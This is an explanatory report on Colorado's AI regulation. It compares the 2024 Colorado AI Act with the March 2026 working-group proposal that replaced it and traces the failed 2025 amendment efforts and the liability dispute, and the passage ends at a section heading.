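# The March 2026 Proposal to Replace the Colorado AI Act

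## The March 2026 proposal and the 2024 law it would replace

On March 17, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis released a draft bill to replace the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 law that set rules for companies using artificial intelligence to decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. A working group that Polis had convened wrote the draft. Its members represented consumers, hospitals, school districts and technology companies, among others, and Polis said they had "reached a unanimous agreement", according to MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor's Support*. The legislature then took up Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 law), which Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) described as a close match for the draft. Polis signed it on May 14, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

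The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) (the proposal) is a thirteen-page draft marked "Version: KILO". It would repeal all of Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act) and replace it with new text in the same part of Colorado's consumer protection statutes. The law firm Covington called the result "a narrower regime focused on disclosure, recordkeeping, and consumer notice". Companies would no longer owe a duty of care against discrimination by their AI systems or have to run risk programs, write impact assessments or report incidents to the state. They would have to tell people when an automated tool plays a part in an important decision. If the decision went against someone, the company would have thirty days to explain the tool's role and tell the person how to correct personal data and request a human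 review, where one is available. If a decision broke discrimination law, the tool's maker and its user would each be liable for their own share of the fault.

State Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 Act, was guarded about the unanimity. She told StateScoop (*Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*) that no legislators had taken part and that, as she understood it, there were "a lot of yes with caveats" among the voting members.

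### Whom and what the 2024 Act covered

Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on May 17, 2024. The enacted text, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), set the law to take effect on February 1, 2026, but lawmakers later moved the date to June 30. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a Future of Privacy Forum policy brief, called the law the first in the US to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively. The European Union's AI Act also has a "high-risk" category.

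A company's duties depended on its role. A developer was any person doing business in Colorado (in law, "person" includes companies) that built or "intentionally and substantially" modified an AI system. A deployer was any person doing business there that used a high-risk AI system. So a software firm that builds a program that scores rental applicants would be a developer, and a landlord who uses the scores would be a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own lending model would be both. A deployer could also become a developer by changing a system it had bought, if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. State privacy laws usually apply only to companies above some threshold of revenue or data, but Rice and colleagues pointed out that the 2024 Act had no such threshold.

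A high-risk AI system was one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". The label therefore followed from what a deployer did with the software, whatever the software was. (A news report by Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* described high-risk systems as typically running traffic systems and utilities, which has no basis in the statute's definition.)

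A consequential decision was one with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight fields: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The brief by Rice and colleagues adds a comma after "material", which would make any material effect enough. The enacted text has no comma there, so its standard is slightly stricter.

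The reach of the 2024 law depended on its definition of "substantial factor". A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was "capable of altering the outcome". A landlord who looked at a score and then made up her own mind would still have used a high-risk system if the score could have changed her decision, even if it didn't. The definition also included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision. Under the proposal, the output must actually have affected the outcome.

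The Act also excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task." It excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, firewalls, video games and a dozen other ordinary technologies, as well as chatbots whose terms of use forbid discriminatory or harmful content, but not if someone used any of these as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. That made the list close to redundant, since a tool that nobody used that way was not high-risk anyway. Rice and colleagues guessed that the sponsor included it for clarity and to head off complaints about breadth. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, still complained to Polis that the definition of AI could describe all software, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

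The Act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, sex, religion, age, disability, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. Differential treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as an applicant's race. Differential impact, which lawyers call disparate impact, happens when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group much more than others, even if nobody intends it. An example is a score that marks down certain postal codes where most residents belong to one minority. The definition excluded testing one's own system for bias and using AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase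 diversity or redress past discrimination.

### The duties

The 2024 law centered on a duty of reasonable care, which required both developers and deployers to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". For developers, the duty covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". Deployers had no such limit, although Rice and colleagues apply the phrase to both. According to the brief, the duty fell short of strict liability, so the owner of a system that discriminated might not have broken the law if they had taken the care that the circumstances and industry standards called for.

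The remaining duties were mostly ways to show that care. A company that carried them out gained a rebuttable presumption, meaning that if the attorney general sued, the court would assume the company had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

Developers had to give the companies that used their systems documentation describing foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, summarizing the training data, and disclosing limitations and discrimination risks. It also had to explain how they had tested the system and what they had done to reduce bias. As far as feasible, developers had to supply whatever those companies needed for their own impact assessments. They also had to post a public statement of which high-risk systems they sold and how they managed the risks.

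The largest requirement for deployers was a risk-management policy and program covering the people, principles and processes for finding and reducing discrimination risks over the life of a system. It had to be reasonable in light of the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and a recognized standard. The Act named two such standards: the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

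Then came the impact assessment, a written review of each high-risk system. The deployer, or a contractor, had to complete one on deploying the system, again at least once a year, and again within ninety days after a substantial modification became available. It had to cover

- the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against it
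- the kinds of data going in and the outputs coming out
- the metrics used to judge performance, and the system's known limitations
- what the deployer told consumers, and how it monitored the system after launch.

Deployers had to keep these assessments for at least three years after they last used the system. They also had to check every year that each system was not causing discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reported that the proposal would remove "audit requirements", but that term is imprecise because the 2024 Act did not make deployers hire an outside auditor or run any particular test. Rice and colleagues wrote that civil society groups had complained about the lack of such requirements because it left companies a lot of room to declare their own systems fair.

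A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees (or the equivalent) could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the developer's disclosed uses, and passed on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had given it. It still had to use reasonable care and give people notice.

The Act gave individuals some rights. Before a consequential decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for and how to contact the deployer. After an adverse decision, it had to give the "principal reason or reasons", including how far and in what way the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data it had processed. The person could correct wrong data. They could also appeal, with human review "if technically feasible", unless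 an appeal was against their own interest, for example because delay might endanger a life. In its letter to Polis, the Colorado Technology Association objected that people cannot tell whether an algorithm discriminated against them, so they would appeal any decision they disliked "simply because it was adverse". The Act did allow people to appeal without any sign of discrimination.

A separate section applied to all AI systems meant to interact with consumers, whether or not they were high-risk. It required companies to tell consumers they were dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

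Finally, the 2024 law gave a deployer ninety days to notify the attorney general after discovering that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination. A developer had ninety days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers about the risk of such discrimination after discovering it or receiving a credible report from a deployer. Industry strongly opposed this requirement. According to Rice and colleagues, developers said they were badly placed to detect discrimination by their customers, and the Connecticut bill on which Colorado's was modeled would not have required them to report it.

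### Enforcement and the affirmative defense

Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act, and violations counted as unfair trade practices. Individuals could not sue under the Act, but it did not affect their claims under other laws.

Companies had an affirmative defense, which defeats a lawsuit even if the violation happened. To use it, a company had to prove two things. The first was that it had found and fixed the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or an internal review. The second was that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework, which could be the NIST framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, another framework at least as strict as the Act, or one that the attorney general designated.

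Suppose a lender's internal review finds that it sent no notices to rejected applicants for two months. The lender would have a defense if it fixed the problem and could show that the rest of its program follows the NIST and ISO standards. It would not have that defense if it had instead learned of the lapse from the attorney general's letter, because following a framework was not enough by itself.

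The Act put a duty of care on both developers and deployers, although StateScoop wrote that it placed blame "solely on one party". The Act did not specify how the two should divide the damages when a person won a discrimination case under another law. This omission matters because joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault.

### The sponsors and the governor's reservations

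Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, sponsored the Act in the Senate. Titone and Representative Manny Rutinel, also Democrats, sponsored it in the House. It passed 28–7 in the Senate and 41–22 in the House, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on identical bills that other states could copy. After Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, Rodriguez went ahead alone, although the Polis administration had asked him to settle for a task force. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

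Polis signed the Act but told lawmakers in an attached letter that he did so "with reservations". In a passage that Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* quoted, he wrote that the Act would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. He worried about the effect on an industry that he credited with critical advances. He thought that a patchwork of state rules could "deter competition in an open market" and that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was "better considered and applied by the federal government".

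His most specific objection was that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one was "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", and he urged legislators to reexamine the idea before the law took effect. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* printed the passage at length. He was right that the Act covered unintended effects. But the definition covered only differential impact that was "unlawful", and Rice and colleagues took that word as a possible sign that the sponsor meant to apply existing civil rights law to AI without expanding it. On that reading, the Act departed less from ordinary discrimination law than the letter suggested, although its duty to look for the problem in advance was new.

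Even so, Polis found the guardrails and the long lead time "adequate for me to sign this legislation today". He asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before 2026. He wanted the legislature to amend the law if Congress had not overridden state AI laws by then.

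## Failed amendments from 2024 to 2025 and the working group's agreement

On June 13, 2024, less than a month after signing the 2024 Act, Polis joined Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Rodriguez in an open letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. According to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group*, they wanted to narrow the definition of AI, put the burden on the developers of high-risk systems instead of the small businesses that use them, and find other ways to welcome the industry. They also wanted to replace up-front disclosure with ordinary enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after something goes wrong, and to turn the consumer's right of appeal into a right to complain to the state.

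The changes to disclosure and appeals would have taken away much of what the Act gave individuals. A renter who lost an apartment because of a score could still have complained to the attorney general, but could no longer have asked the landlord for a human review. The March 2026 proposal made neither change. After two bills had failed, a new group of negotiators instead gave up the duty of care and the paperwork that went with it.

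### The 2024 task force

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) created the first group of negotiators, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, by statute, although the Gazette credited the letter with convening it. Rodriguez chaired the 26-member task force, Titone was vice chair, and two other legislators had seats. The other members included people from trade groups, companies, universities, organized labor, and consumer and civil liberties groups.

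The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. It heard from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Consumer Reports, and from state agencies. Presentations took up most of the meetings, and only the last one was about the recommendations. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, proposed no wording for a new law. It sorted the issues by how close the members were to agreeing.

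| How close agreement was | Examples |
|---|---|
| Apparent consensus | A "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the task force did not name |
| Achievable with more time | Which decisions count as consequential; the lists of exemptions; the documentation developers give deployers; when impact assessments are due |
| Dependent on trades between several parts of the law | The definition of algorithmic discrimination; the definition of a substantial modification; what companies must tell the attorney general; the deployer's risk program |
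| Firm disagreement | The definition of "substantial factor"; the duty of care; the exemption for deployers with fewer than fifty employees; a right to cure violations; trade secrets; the right to appeal; the attorney general's rulemaking and possibly the start date |

The firm disagreements were over the Act's central provisions, so minor changes elsewhere would not have settled them. They concerned which systems the Act covered, what duties companies had to people, and what a person could do about a bad decision.

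Some issues depended on trades. For example, the task force thought that people's willingness to change the rules on reporting to the attorney general might depend on what happened to the explanations that companies owed consumers directly. The March 2026 proposal makes roughly that trade by dropping the reports to the state and keeping the explanations. The task force's examples did not include how a developer and a deployer should share liability, the issue that caused the talks to fail six months later.

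### Senate Bill 25-318

Rodriguez introduced his first bill to amend the law, Senate Bill 25-318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the legislative session ended. By his own account, he already knew it lacked consensus. The bill would have expanded the small-business exemptions, narrowed the right to appeal, dropped the duty to report discrimination risks to the state, and clarified the affirmative defense, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. The exemption for small deployers would have covered those with fewer than a hundred workers, up from fewer than fifty. The bill would also have delayed much of the costly part of the law until 2027, and until 2029 for some small businesses.

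The law firm McDermott Will & Emery wrote in *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* that the bill would also have removed the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessment requirements. The claim about impact assessments is doubtful, because Weiser (2025) complained in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* that the bill left too many obligations on deployers and argued that impact assessments belonged with developers, if anywhere.

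Weiser's objections mattered because only he could enforce the law. He called the bill "inadequate" and warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. He suggested that, as a first step, deployers might only have to disclose that they were using AI in consequential decisions. If the legislature could not fix the bill in the days remaining, he wanted a one-year delay.

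Industry groups also disliked the bill. Ruthie Barko of the trade group TechNet said it still did not make clear when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Her members had hoped the law would cover only decisions that no human reviewed. The bill also gave companies just seven days to cure a violation. Jenifer Waller, president of the Colorado Bankers Association, told the committee that the bill exempted antifraud software except when a bank used it for a consequential decision, which now included denying a good or service. As she read it, a bank would have to notify a customer every time it blocked a suspicious card payment.

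Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who had served on the task force, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch" in a text message to The Colorado Sun. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, said her side had given industry "90% of what they wanted" and that technology companies could not agree among themselves on how the state should regulate them.

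The hearing on May 5 lasted less than an hour. The official record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses. Five opposed the bill, three wanted to amend it, and Forseth was neutral. McDermott wrote that the committee heard from supporters as well as opponents, but the record lists no supporters.

Rodriguez had a fallback amendment that would have replaced the whole bill with a delay from February 1 to April 14, 2026. Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, asked for a delay to the end of 2026 instead. When Rodriguez asked her whether the bill was at least an improvement, she said her board had considered the question, and if it had thought so, the association would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill outright. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, then proposed a delay to January 1, 2027,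 which the committee's Democrats voted down 4–3. Rodriguez asked the committee to kill his own bill, and it did so by a vote of 5–2.

The technology association preferred no bill to this one, even though the 2024 Act would take effect in nine months. That position makes sense only if it expected to get more time another way. Later that day, Polis and Weiser wrote to lawmakers asking them to delay the Act until January 2027. Senator Michael Bennet, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, all Democrats, also signed the letter.

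The following night, supporters of a delay tried to attach one to Senate Bill 322, an unrelated bill about how the attorney general handles consumer protection claims. The bill had to get through a preliminary stage in the House by midnight. Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, argued that "cooler heads must prevail", according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*. Titone replied that companies had already had plenty of time. If lawmakers kept giving them more, she said, "they're going to try to repeal the law".

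The House passed the amended bill on a voice vote after 11:30 p.m., but it still had to approve a report on the evening's work. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) reported that a motion to cut off amendments to that report failed 30–34. This let Titone and Representative Yara Zokaie talk until 11:59, when the speaker stopped business and the bill died. The speaker stopped because a House still sitting after midnight would have risked ending its session a day early, with more than a dozen other bills unfinished.

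### The August 2025 special session

Polis called lawmakers back on August 21, 2025, mainly to close a budget gap of roughly $750 million, and put AI on the agenda as well. Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, counted four competing bills:

- Senate Bill 25B-004, from Rodriguez and Titone, would have replaced the 2024 Act with a "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act" built on disclosure.
- House Bill 25B-1008, from a bipartisan group, would have repealed nearly all of the Act and left a small disclosure requirement.
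- House Bill 25B-1009 would have limited the Act to employment and public safety, with delays and exemptions.
- Senate Bill 25B-008, from Baisley, would have repealed the Act and affirmed that existing consumer protection law applies whatever technology a company uses.

A Senate committee rejected Baisley's bill 3–2, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The main contest was between Rodriguez's bill and House Bill 1008, which the technology industry and schools backed. Consumer groups thought House Bill 1008 left people with almost no protections. EPIC, a privacy organization, said it would "strip away all the protections" of the 2024 Act. On the second day of the session, its sponsors gave up on rewriting the rules. Wilson reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* that a House committee voted 8–3 to amend the bill so that it would only delay the Act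 until October 2026.

Rodriguez's bill shows how far the sponsors of the 2024 Act had moved. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency* had no duty of care, no risk programs and no annual impact assessments by deployers. It would have required developers to give deployers an analysis of how the system might lead them to break consumer protection or discrimination law. Deployers would have had to tell people beforehand that they were using an algorithm, including its trade name and version number. Within thirty days after using it, they would have had to send each affected person a list of the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced the output. People could have seen and corrected their data, but the bill gave them no right to a human review.

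The main concession that business won in March 2026 was the end of compulsory risk programs and impact assessments. The Act's sponsors had already included this in a bill they wrote seven months earlier, but they wanted liability in return.

Consumer and labor groups liked the exchange. Of the 45 witnesses listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025), 26 supported the bill, 14 asked for amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral. One opponent was Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist who later helped broker the 2026 agreement. More than fifty civil society organizations backed the bill, according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*. On the other side, more than a hundred companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to shape the bill, according to an Axios count cited by Simon.

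#### How liability broke the deal

The bill made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that use of the system "facilitated". If a court awarded a rejected job applicant $100,000 and found the employer 80 percent at fault and the software's developer 20 percent, the applicant could collect the full amount from the developer. The developer would then have to seek $80,000 from the employer, and would bear that loss if the employer had gone bankrupt.

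Under the original text, a developer could avoid liability only by showing that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. The developer also had to show that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had expressly forbidden it.

On Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez proposed a different version on the Senate floor. According to The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, it would have made the developer share liability if the deployer used the system for its advertised purpose, used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate, or had not materially altered the output with its own data and judgment. A developer who paid could seek a contribution from the deployer, with a court setting the percentages. Simon described this as removing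 the developers' protections. Both versions would have held a developer liable when a customer used the product exactly as advertised, but under Rodriguez's, forbidding a use in the documentation would apparently no longer have protected a developer who could anticipate that use.

Rodriguez reasoned that a deployer buys a system without knowing everything about how it works, and that people would otherwise sue the deployer for bias that came from the developer. At the August 21 hearing, he asked Adams Price, chairman of the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if a customer uses its system unmodified and as intended, and it does harm. Price answered that "someone should have liability," but not both companies. He said a developer has no relationship with the consumer and cannot see what happens there. He did not say who should pay in the case Rodriguez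 had described.

The business coalition also argued that developers don't make hiring decisions and often can't see the customer data that would show whether a decision was discriminatory. It said shared liability might encourage employers to hand such decisions to a software vendor and let the vendor take the blame. The state government was also worried because it buys AI systems. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer in the governor's technology office, warned of "substantial legal liability" for the state if a vendor misused one.

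Rodriguez withdrew the liability amendment the same night to keep negotiating. He had already replaced the list of twenty characteristics with a general description that people could request. He had also gotten the bill through the appropriations committee, by a 4–3 vote, only after a membership change that The Colorado Sun called highly unusual. The committee went from four Democrats and three Republicans to five and two, and a Democratic senator who seemed to oppose the bill lost his committee seat.

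Negotiators had a tentative deal by late Sunday. According to Wilson's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*, it would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct their data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer, labor and education groups had come together, but that "big tech" had refused because "they don't like the liability". A director of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the deal "fell short". Representatives of the largest technology companies had complained on Sunday that the negotiators had excluded them.

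Titone said these companies "did not want any liability". Her claim goes further than the public testimony, in which business witnesses said developers and deployers should each answer for what they control. But Price's exchange with Rodriguez shows why Titone might have understood their position that way.

With no deal, Rodriguez cut everything from his bill except a delay of the Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Titone took her name off the bill, telling The Colorado Sun that she would not support "kicking the can down the road". The Senate passed it 29–3. The House first voted for October 1, then accepted June 30 and passed the bill 48–14 on August 26, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025). Polis signed it on August 28, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004*.

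Simon, who favored the 2024 Act, saw the outcome as proof that it was resilient. He argued that all the lobbying had only delayed the Act by a few months and that every core provision had survived. That was true of the text in August 2025, but the March 2026 proposal removed risk and impact assessments, the first provisions on his list of survivors. The Act had survived because nobody could agree on a replacement, and few of the people with influence over it wanted it to take effect as written.

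### A working group without legislators

Polis tried again with a letter dated October 13, 2025, convening what became the Colorado AI Policy Working Group. He asked for evidence-based policies that would reduce bias, avoid ambiguity and help innovation, in keeping with national standards. He told the members to look at other states' laws, including California's, and to consider enforcement together with the duties of developers and deployers. "Colorado should not go it alone," he wrote, repeating his preference for a federal law.

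Reports differ on the size of the group. The Gazette counted 19 members plus two nonvoting members, while the Kiowa County Press and The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* both gave 18. The Denver Post divided them into three blocs: developers of AI, the companies and agencies that use it, and labor and advocacy groups. The separate bloc for AI users was consistent with the split in August, when schools and at least some businesses accepted a deal that large developers rejected.

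Only five people from the 2024 task force returned, including Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado. The new group also included Burrows, whose firm Range Ventures invests in Colorado companies; Roger Gose, technology director of a Garfield County school district; and Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, a consumer advocacy group.

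This time the group included no legislators or lobbyists, and a professional facilitator ran the talks. Furman said she had suggested a facilitator a year earlier, and in August the Chamber had proposed a similar group under a mediator. Organizations that lobby could still take part despite the ban on lobbyists. The Chamber and the Colorado Technology Association, which had helped lead the business side in the special session, both joined the new group.

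Furman told The Gazette that enforcement was still the main sticking point and that the schedule was "aggressive". She said she would support another delay if the group failed.

#### The closed meetings

The 2024 task force had posted its presentations, handouts and draft recommendations online, but the new group's meetings were "not fully open to the public", according to the Kiowa County Press.

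Polis defended the format by saying that, without elected officials in the room, "those who know this issue best" could develop the framework. Another argument for the format is practical, since members meeting in private can try out a compromise without having to defend it to allies the same day. During the special session, by contrast, people shouted in the halls of the Capitol, lobbyists crowded the building, and a concession that one side made in the evening could be gone by morning.

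According to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*, Burrows and Sam Gilman, also of the Community Economic Defense Project, carried proposals between the business and consumer sides. "We were pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided," Burrows said. Working out liability and enforcement alone took hundreds of hours.

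The objection is that neither the lawmakers who would have to pass the law nor the people who would have to live under it could see how the group reached its terms. Coltrain and Klamann's Denver Post article, *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, described "a small, cloistered group" whose work now had to get past lawmakers and lobbyists who had not taken part. After the draft reached the legislature as a bill, Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* also described it as a compromise "negotiated behind closed doors".

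The working group reached an agreement behind closed doors after open hearings had failed to produce one. It's hard to credit privacy for much of that, because negotiators also kept the terms of the August 2025 deal private, and that deal lasted one night. Time and membership seem to have mattered more. The working group had five months instead of five days, and it included the trade association of the technology companies that had complained of being shut out in August.

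The June 30 deadline also helped. Coltrain and Klamann compared the 2024 Act to a cudgel meant to force lawmakers to improve it.

### What "unanimous" meant

The members voted unanimously to adopt the draft framework, but nearly all of them also voted for "targeted revisions", which Coltrain and Klamann said meant they wanted amendments. These were the caveats Titone referred to. Burrows said he was one of the few who voted for the text as it stood. The Colorado Technology Association told reporters that it had voted to move the framework forward on the basis of such revisions, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026).

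The working group voted unanimously to send the draft to the legislature, but its members were far from agreeing on the wording. Coltrain and Klamann warned that the members might each want different changes, and that one member's revision could upset another.

News reports named only a few of the open disputes. One was whether to exempt hospitals and insurers entirely, which came up late and helped delay the final vote several times. Another was the right to cure. Burrows described it as a sticking point, and The Gazette (2026) incorrectly reported that the group had left it out of the draft. The draft gives companies ninety days to cure a violation, as The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reported. Talks on other parts of the text ran into the night before the announcement, leading Furman to suggest postponing the vote again. Even on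 the day of the release, she said the framework "isn't a completely finished product" and that revisions were still coming in.

The members also had not agreed on how to get the draft through the legislature. Furman hoped they would stay united as others proposed changes. Robinson said the process from there was "clear as mud".

Much depended on Rodriguez, who had killed one of his own bills and gutted another within the past year. He told KUNC that "the devil's in the details" and that he wanted the law to have teeth. His priorities were that people know about the decision and have a chance to correct it. He was warmer the day after the release, in an interview for Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026). He said that parts still needed tweaks, but that the group had kept the important provisions on transparency and discrimination, and that he was willing to sponsor a bill once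 he had vetted the draft. His caveats mattered less than Titone had feared. When Rodriguez brought the bill forward in May, he estimated that "98%" of it came from the group's proposal.

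## Which systems and decisions the proposal covers

The duties in the March 2026 proposal apply only to companies that build or use "covered ADMT". A tool is covered if it counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT), is used for a decision in one of seven fields such as housing or employment, and produces output that "materially influences" that decision. A company whose tool meets all three conditions may still be exempt because of its industry.

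### What counts as ADMT

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as any technology that "processes personal information and uses computation to generate output", if someone uses that output "to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. The output can be a prediction, recommendation, ranking, score or "other information".

This definition doesn't mention AI, and in one respect it is wider than the old one. The 2024 Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) covered machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which describes software that learns from data better than software that follows a fixed formula. Suppose a lender's program gives applicants ten points for each year in their current job and rejects anyone with fewer than fifty. The program doesn't learn from data, but it processes personal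 information and computes a score, so it appears to be ADMT. The 2026 law has nearly the same definition. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to confirm that if-then cutoffs of this kind are not covered.

The draft excludes basic software, including web hosting, firewalls, spam filters, spell-checkers, calculators, databases and some spreadsheets. Unlike the 2024 Act, it makes no exception for tools that become a substantial factor in a decision, so a calculator is excluded however much a loan officer relies on it. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning. A reader could take those conditions to apply to databases too, in which case a database with built-in machine learning would not be excluded.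 Oddly, a lender's formula may be excluded if a clerk works it out in a spreadsheet but covered if it runs on the lender's website.

The proposal also excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of ...". Read literally, this exclusion covers only tools that help someone check paperwork. If "of" is a typo for "or", it covers any tool that prepares material for a person to read. The 2026 law kept the "of", but *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a summary of the later draft rules by the law firm Fisher Phillips, omits "of administrative processing" and so gives the exclusion its wider meaning.

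The definition excludes a general chatbot if nobody has advertised, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and if its acceptable use policy prohibits generating content for one. A chatbot company could probably meet both conditions by adding that prohibition to its terms and keeping hiring and lending out of its marketing and contracts. The draft does not require the company to enforce the prohibition.

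### The seven fields and the decisions left out

The seven fields, or "domains", are education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. The 2024 Act had an eighth, legal services, which the working group dropped. So a private legal aid office that used software to choose its clients would probably have no duties under the proposal toward the people it turned away.

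The remaining fields are largely the same but more specific, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026). Housing means the lease or purchase of residential real estate in Colorado. Insurance includes claims as well as prices and coverage, and public benefits include renewals. For employment, the draft uses another state statute's definitions of employer and employee, which appear to leave out independent contractors.

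The 2024 Act protected only Colorado residents. The proposal would also protect anyone whom a company doing business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there, such as a Texan who applies for an apartment in Denver.

The decision must also be serious enough, but the draft's test for this is unclear. It covers decisions that materially affect a person's access to something, and decisions that set a different price or different terms for that person. It then adds that the effect must be "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" access, without making clear whether this condition applies to both kinds of decision. Law and the Workplace (2026), an employment law blog, applied it to both. The 2026 law applies it only to prices and terms, which makes more sense, since a refusal obviously limits access.

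The condition narrows which pricing decisions are covered. For example, a landlord might use a risk score to charge some tenants a deposit of two months' rent instead of one. Under the 2024 Act, a significant effect on the terms of the lease was enough for the decision to be covered. Under the proposal, the larger deposit would also have to be likely to keep people out of the apartment or seriously delay them. It might do that to a tenant with no savings but not to one with plenty, and the draft doesn't specify which tenant a company should consider.

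The proposal excludes routine decisions, such as scheduling, customer service triage and adapting lessons for a classroom, but only if they don't materially affect anyone's access to a service or its price. This makes the exclusion partly circular, because a company has to work out whether a decision has a material effect before it can call the decision routine.

The exclusion for advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation has no such condition. An algorithm that determines who sees a job advertisement would be outside the law, although people who never see the advertisement are unlikely to apply. A bank's software for recommending one credit card over another would also be outside the law, even if the recommended card is more expensive. If the bank then used a score to reject the customer's application, the law would cover that decision.

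The draft also excludes activities related to cybersecurity and fraud prevention, including identity checks and controls against money laundering. This exclusion addresses the Colorado Bankers Association's 2025 complaint about blocked card payments. Facial recognition is excluded only if its sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

The fraud exclusion could be broad, because the draft leaves unclear whether it covers only the flagging of suspected fraud or also what an agency does in response. For example, a state agency's software might flag a family for suspected fraud, and the agency might then stop the family's food assistance. The flag is part of fraud prevention, but stopping the benefit is a decision the proposal would otherwise cover.

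### The "materially influences" test

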